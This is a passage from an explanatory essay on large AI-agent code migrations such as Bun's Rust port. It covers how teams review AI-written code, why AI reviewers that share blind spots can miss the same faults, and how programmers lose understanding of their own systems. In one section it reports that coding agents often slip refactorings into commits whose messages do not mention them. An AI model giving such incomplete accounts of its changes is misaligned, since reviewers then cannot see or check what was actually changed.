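Kelley was right that passing the tests was not enough to show that the code was sound, and Sumner did not treat it as enough for a release. The stable version came out 14 weeks after the merge. In the meantime, people were using the Rust version through Claude Code and a public preview, so users did some of the checking. That was acceptable for a tool whose users could go back to the previous version, but it would be a poor way to find mistakes in a payroll system.

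### Where people spent their time

Anthropic's migration guide tells teams to "review loop results, not code" and to spend most of their own time on the translation rules and testing them. This takes far less reading than reviewing the code. Bun's 600-line porting guide would take an hour and a half to read at the same 400 lines an hour, and a mistake in it could affect any of the 1,448 files.

To test the rules, Sumner had one agent translate three files by following the guide and another translate the same files as an experienced Rust programmer would. A third agent compared the results and proposed new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole port. Krieger, whose port from Python to TypeScript had a new design, tested his rules by porting the whole program. After each of the first two runs, he revised the rules, threw the code away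 and started again. He kept the result of the third run.

GitHub's engineers reviewed the Copilot port in parts. According to a heading in Jovanović's newsletter, no human read all 800,000 lines. The port's 128 pull requests arrived at a rate of nearly nine a week, and an average one would have taken nearly 16 hours to read. Toub's colleagues would have needed to do more than 130 hours of reading each week to cover every line. Dividing the port at least let them check each part while it was new.

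Copilot Cowork's engineers concentrated on risky and disputed changes. On the day nine of them merged 1,211 pull requests, each engineer had an average of three and a half minutes per pull request, assuming an eight-hour day. That is enough time to read a summary and a few important lines.

### What AI reviewers catch, and what they miss together

AI reviewers can find subtle faults. In the example where Bun's code released a connection's memory too early, the reviewer worked out that the program would later release the same memory again. The code compiled and looked plausible, so a tired person could easily have approved it. Sumner gives three such examples but no estimate of how many faults the reviewers missed.

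A second reviewer helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Suppose a port contains 100 mistakes and each of two reviewers finds 80. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer finds 80% of the 20 that the first one missed, so only four get past both. If they miss the same ones, all 20 get through.

Claude agents both wrote and reviewed Bun's code. Starting a reviewer in a fresh session keeps it from seeing the writing agent's reasoning, but both agents still have the same training on Rust. If a model wrongly treats two similar commands as equivalent, it can make that mistake when writing the code and then approve it twice when reviewing.

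The reviewers' own reports won't reveal mistakes that they both miss. A team might estimate the total number of mistakes in the way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

**estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both**

If the reviewers' misses are unrelated, about 64 mistakes will appear on both lists, and the estimate is 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100, which is correct. If both reviewers find the same 80, the estimate is 80 × 80 ÷ 80 = 80, and the team would conclude that it had found everything when 20 mistakes remained.

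In Anthropic's guide, disagreements between two reviewers go to a third agent, but that doesn't help when both have missed the same thing. Reviewers from different companies may be less likely to miss the same things. A person can also read a random sample of the code that both reviewers approved. If someone reads 300 randomly chosen functions and finds nothing wrong, the share of faulty functions is probably below 1%, assuming the reader would recognize a fault. A program with 20,000 functions could still have up to 200 faulty ones. Sampling is a good way to judge the review process, but it won't find most of the individual mistakes.

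More rounds of review don't guarantee a steady improvement either, as the late jump in corrections to Abenhaïm's AICode showed.

Having several reviewers could make each one less careful if they rely on the others to catch mistakes. Bun's reviewers were assigned only to find faults, and they worked from a written guide. This may have reduced the risk, but nobody has repeated the port without these measures to compare the results.

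### Refactorings hidden in other changes

Agents often make review harder by refactoring code while making other changes. Horikawa and colleagues found that 36.6% of the 51,412 refactorings in their sample were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. An earlier version of the paper, which counted far fewer refactorings, put the figure at 53.9%.

Even 36.6% is probably an underestimate, because the researchers' keywords for refactoring included words as common as "add" and "fix".

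Mixing refactorings with bug fixes makes mistakes harder to see because the reviewer has to check that the refactorings preserve behaviour and that the fixes change it. If a five-line fix arrives among 200 lines of renamed variables, the reviewer has to find those five lines before judging them. A team can tell its agents to submit refactorings separately. It can also run a detection tool like the one Horikawa and colleagues used, which lists the renamed and moved code so that the reviewer can concentrate on the rest.

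Developers accept most of what agents submit. In the same sample, they merged 86.9% of 12,256 agent pull requests, nearly all of them from OpenAI's Codex. At Microsoft, engineers merged 61% of the agent pull requests for the main .NET repository, where a mistake can affect many other programs.

A high acceptance rate can mean the code is good or the reviewers are lenient. In a small project, the person who approves a change is often the one who asked for it. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of agents' pull requests needed fixes after review, so acceptance doesn't mean the agent got the code right the first time.

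### Who answers for unread code

Agents have begun to approve changes as well as write them. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) describes a product that reviews, fixes and approves pull requests under policies the team sets. An approval from such a product shows that a change met the policy, but it does not identify anyone who examined the change and can defend it.

Microsoft's .NET team says it has "full ownership for everything we ship", including code from agents. People can take responsibility for work they haven't personally checked. A finance director, for example, signs a company's accounts without seeing every invoice, relying on internal controls and on auditors who examine a sample. The signature has value because those controls exist and the director can refuse to sign.

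Someone could sign for a rewrite on the same basis. They would need to know which tests ran, which parts of the code people read, and how to return to the old version. They would also need the power to delay the release, because otherwise the company would have someone to blame but the code would be no safer.

### What people should read first

A team with 100 hours for reading can cover 40,000 lines, or 4% of a million-line rewrite. It should spend them where a mistake would do the most harm and be hardest to undo. In an online shop, the priorities might look like this:

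| Code | What a mistake could do | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, access rights, data deletion | Take money, expose private data or destroy records | Two people read every line |
| Orders, stock, emails | Cause costly errors that staff can usually put right | AI reviewers, with a person reading the changes they disagree about |
| Page layout, internal reports | Cause errors that are easy to see and fix | AI reviewers, with a person reading a random sample |

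Access rights belong at the top even though they involve no money. If a rewritten program lets any customer open another customer's invoices, no error message appears, and the shop can't undo the disclosure.

Some risky lines are easy to find. Bun's 27,000 lines of unsafe Rust, which the compiler can't fully check, would take one person about 68 hours to read, compared with 2,500 hours for the whole port. In Anthropic's guide, agents mark anything they could not translate confidently, so people can review those parts too. Someone should also read every change to a test's expected answer.

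A reviewer should start with an operation such as charging a card and trace back through all the code that affects it, because file names are a poor guide to risk. In the shop, that code would include the function that rounds the discount, even if it is only a few lines long and sits in a file of general-purpose helpers.

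## What happens to people's understanding of the system?

People usually understand code an AI wrote for them less well than code they wrote themselves, though better than code they have never seen. A large rewrite can leave a team with a whole program that hardly anyone has seen. Some programmers report that this makes failures harder to fix, but nobody has properly measured the effect.

### Knowledge that never reaches the code

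*Programming as Theory Building*, by the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), is the classic account of what a team can lose. Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build as they work, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory. Someone who has it can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the real world, justify how it is written, and see how a new requirement fits in. Unlike the fixes that Spolsky worried about losing, this knowledge was never in the code.

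In one of his examples, the group that wrote a compiler gave a second group the full code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice, so that the second group could extend the compiler to a slightly larger language. Several times, the second group proposed awkward additions that ignored features the documents discussed at length. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

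Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if computers still run it. To keep it alive, new programmers have to work closely with people who already understand it.

If he was right, an agent can deliver a working program without the understanding that writing it would have produced. People who knew the old program may also be misled by outdated knowledge. Ginac (2026) gives an invented example in *Epistemological Debt*. An engineer built the code that retries failed payments and still knows it better than anyone. Over six months, she approves a series of AI-written changes to it, all of which pass the tests. When customers report duplicate charges, she goes straight to the check that should prevent them and finds it working. One of the changes had moved the step that creates the payment number, so every retry now gets a new number and looks like a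 new payment. She had reviewed that change without updating her understanding of how the code worked.

A port that keeps the old design, like Bun's, reduces this problem. A full redesign makes much more of their knowledge obsolete at once.

### When the makers have already left

Naur's argument is a weaker objection to rewriting a legacy system that nobody understands any more. By his definition such a program is already dead, so rewriting it would destroy little understanding. He advised against trying to revive such programs and thought a new team should usually discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which would cost no more and probably give a better result.

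Ginac argues that Naur's argument doesn't support AI rewrites, because Naur's new team would gain its understanding by solving the problem. If an agent solves it instead, the company gets new code that its programmers understand no better than the old.

How far this applies depends on what people do during the rewrite. A newcomer who listed an old program's rules by hand, as Alves did for the UFMG study, would probably learn a lot. So would someone who investigated every difference between the old and new programs. A newcomer who only read the agent's final summary would learn much less.

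Naur's stronger claim, that documents alone can never restore a program's theory, also goes beyond his evidence. He offered two cases and a philosophical argument, and he wrote long before programmers could question an AI about every line.

### What experiments have found

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had fifteen graduate students each add two similar features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line web application for sports data, the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot. After each feature, the students answered questions about the code, such as what would happen if someone removed a particular block.

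| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first part of the feature | 21 min 22 s | 10 min 32 s |
| Tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Score on the questions | 52% | 48% |

The difference in question scores could easily be due to chance, and with 15 people the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. But everyone used Copilot second, and their scores didn't rise, although the half hour they had already spent in the same program should have raised them.

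The students who understood the code best while using Copilot went back to look at code an average of 10.8 times after writing it, compared with 2.3 times for the others. This may have helped them understand it, or stronger programmers may be more likely to check.

With Copilot, the students still wrote some of the code themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a web game based on tic-tac-toe with either a coding agent that edits files directly or a chatbot that gives only short, general examples. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

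All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Similarly, if a team takes over a well-made AI rewrite, the quality of the code could make up for some of what the team doesn't know about it.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles repairing a failure. Its 35 participants, who included students, researchers and professional developers, wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both pieces, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find the faults without help.

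| Code | Faults found | Time per fault, adjusted for experience and task |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Using the chatbot saved the participants about 10 minutes of programming and added 30 seconds to the search for faults, so they would have needed about 20 such searches to lose the time they had saved. But they also missed more faults, and they were searching short functions soon after producing them.

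The third row is more relevant to a large rewrite, because most of the team will have neither written the code nor asked for it piece by piece. People took 2.7 times as long to find a fault in unfamiliar code as in their own. This may understate the difficulty, since the participants had a description of what each function should do and knew which function contained the faults.

AI help can also affect what programmers learn about their tools. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full answer. The AI group was not significantly faster. It averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the developers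 without AI had made more errors and fixed them themselves.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two who had it write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result, averaged 86%. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so this is only a hint that people can have an assistant write their code and still understand it.

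### Cognitive debt

Programmers have started to call this loss cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) defines it as the gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what they need to understand to do their work. No programmer understands all of a large system, which causes no trouble as long as someone on the team understands each part.

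*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that had been adding features quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unrelated parts of its product. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Cleaning up the code would not have given them that understanding. An agent can therefore reduce a program's technical debt while its owners' cognitive debt grows.

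Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found reports that engineers avoided code they no longer trusted, newcomers took longer to learn a system, and repairs took longer. One writer contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does, though these times are illustrative and were not measured. The review does not estimate how common these experiences are.

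Recovery time is an unreliable measure of how well a team understands its system. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) describes a standard version of it, the time it takes to recover from a release that fails and needs immediate attention. A team can do this in five minutes by switching back to the previous version, without knowing what went wrong. Ginac proposes measuring the time from noticing a failure to finding its cause. A lack of understanding should mainly lengthen this search, because good monitoring can reveal a failure quickly even if nobody understands the program.

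Ginac also explains how to test this. Researchers would compare companies that rely heavily on AI with similar ones that don't, and allow for differences in staff turnover and in the complexity of their systems. They would also assess beforehand how well people understood the code. Nobody has run such a study yet.

### What agents can write down

Agents can also add to what people know about a system. They can read every file in an old program, which few employees have time to do, and list its rules along with the lines that implement them. Anthropic's code modernization plugin does this before it rewrites anything.

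Meta (2026) describes a larger effort to record what its engineers knew. Its agents were struggling with a data-processing system that spans more than 4,100 files in three languages. Adding one data field required matching changes to six subsystems. The agents often guessed and produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

Meta assigned more than 50 specialized AI tasks to studying the system. Eleven agents read all the files and answered the same five questions about each part:

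1. What does it configure?
2. How do people usually modify it?
3. Which patterns that aren't obvious cause failures?
4. What does it depend on elsewhere?
5. What unwritten knowledge is buried in the code comments?

Other agents turned the answers into 59 short guides of 25 to 35 lines each, and reviewing agents looked for mistakes in several rounds. The guides record more than 50 patterns that nobody had documented. For example, two modes use different names for the same field, and confusing the names gives wrong results without an error message. Dozens of values are marked "deprecated", but the system still needs them to read existing data. An agent asked to tidy the code might well have removed them.

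In early tests on six tasks, agents with the guides used about 40% fewer tokens and tool calls. Meta also reports that the guides cut some complicated work from about two days of research and conversations with engineers to about 30 minutes. Earlier tests on open-source projects found little benefit from instruction files. Meta attributes the difference to the models' training data, which includes well-known open-source projects but not Meta's private code.

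Meta says much of this knowledge had existed only in engineers' heads. But the agents worked from files, so they could recover only what had left some trace in the code or comments. They could see that an old value must stay, but not the reason if nobody had written it down. Meta also measured how well agents worked with the guides, but didn't measure whether its engineers understood the system better.

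Written knowledge also goes out of date. Amazon says one of its March 2026 service incidents happened after an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Ginac, who recounts the incident, notes that the public record does not show what the engineer understood. Meta's agents recheck their guides every few weeks because an outdated guide can be worse than having no guide.

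### Banks and COBOL

Many of banks' central systems are written in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that nearly 40% of the world's banks still depend on it. OpenAI, which sells AI models to businesses, says its models have become better at understanding COBOL and converting it to newer languages. Experts still have to supervise the work, and fewer and fewer people understand the old code well enough to do so.

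Suppose a bank's COBOL program calculates interest using a 365-day year, except for one old type of account, where it uses 360 days. On $10,000 at 5%, a 30-day month earns:

- **365-day year:** $10,000 × 0.05 × 30 ÷ 365 = $41.10
- **360-day year:** $10,000 × 0.05 × 30 ÷ 360 = $41.67

An agent can find the line of code that creates the exception and count the accounts it affects. But the code doesn't show whether a contract promises those customers the extra 57 cents or a programmer took a shortcut in 1983. Someone has to find the contract or ask a person who remembers. Extracting the rules still helps a lot, because it gives the bank a specific question that it can ask before the last person who knows the answer retires.

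Banks can also leave the old program in place. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes an employee who reads a balance from a decades-old terminal and types it into a newer web form. AI could take over such work and spare the bank a replacement that would take years. PYMNTS's *AI Expands Banks’ Options for Modernizing Legacy Cores* (2026) describes AI as a new way to link old central systems to newer applications. Keeping the old program avoids the risks of a rewrite, but when the COBOL fails, the bank still needs someone who understands it.

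These reports from September and October 2026 describe what AI could do for banks, and none gives results from a finished migration. The successes of Bun and the Copilot runtime are only a rough guide to how a bank's migration would go, because a bank whose COBOL programmers have retired may have neither expert supervisors nor good tests.

### If agents do the maintaining

One reply is that people won't need to understand the code if agents maintain it, just as most programmers never read the machine instructions that a compiler produces. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) describes a future with a similar division, in which agents hold the knowledge of the software and people that of the organization and its goals.

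The comparison with compilers is helpful but incomplete. A programming language has a precise definition, so two correct compilers should give a program the same meaning. An instruction in English can leave important choices to the agent, such as the order of events when AICode's panel reopened.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer whose team gives bugs to AI because people can't understand the code, then runs regression tests on the result. This keeps the software working, but people still don't understand the code, and the team becomes more dependent on AI. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions with AI assistants, found that developers often reported only that something was "still not working" and left the diagnosis to the assistant. It warns that the assistant could become the only means of checking whether the code is correct. Tests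 that people wrote independently, or a copy of the old program, would give the team another way to check.

People still need to know enough to recognize a bad result and limit the damage. Suppose that one night the shop's new program starts charging customers twice. Whoever is on call needs to know how to stop payments without losing orders, whether the old version can read the new data, and who can arrange refunds. None of this requires reading the code. But if the AI service is also unavailable, somebody has to find the cause without it, and that takes the kind of understanding Naur described.

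### How teams can keep their understanding

A team can start by recording reasons when it makes decisions, because they may be impossible to recover later. Storey recommends short decision records that explain what a team chose, why, and what it rejected. If the shop asks its accountant about the rounding, its record might read:

> We round each invoice line before adding them up, because customers check that the lines add up to the total. Rounding once at the end is simpler, but can leave the total a cent off. Ask the accountant before changing this.

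An agent can draft such a record from a conversation, but someone who knows the answer has to check it. Storey warns that if agents write all the documentation, a team can appear to understand its system when nobody does.

Requiring people to explain code before they accept it has some experimental support. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), two groups of beginners built equally good programs with the same AI, but only one group had to explain the AI's code as they went. That group's success rate on a later repair task was 38 percentage points higher. Experienced programmers may benefit less. Nobody could explain a million lines of code this way, but a team could apply the rule to the parts where a mistake would do the most harm.

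For those parts, Ginac suggests that an engineer also work out the change without AI before accepting the agent's version. This takes extra time, and he does not claim to have shown that it works. The engineer who built the payment retries might have noticed that the payment number had moved if she had tried to make the change herself.

Walkthroughs, in which programmers explain code they did not write, can spread understanding through a team, as code review does. A team can also test its understanding by planting a fault in a practice copy of the system and measuring how long people take to find the cause without AI. If the team runs this test with similar faults before and after a rewrite, it can see whether diagnosis has become slower and which parts of the program nobody can explain.
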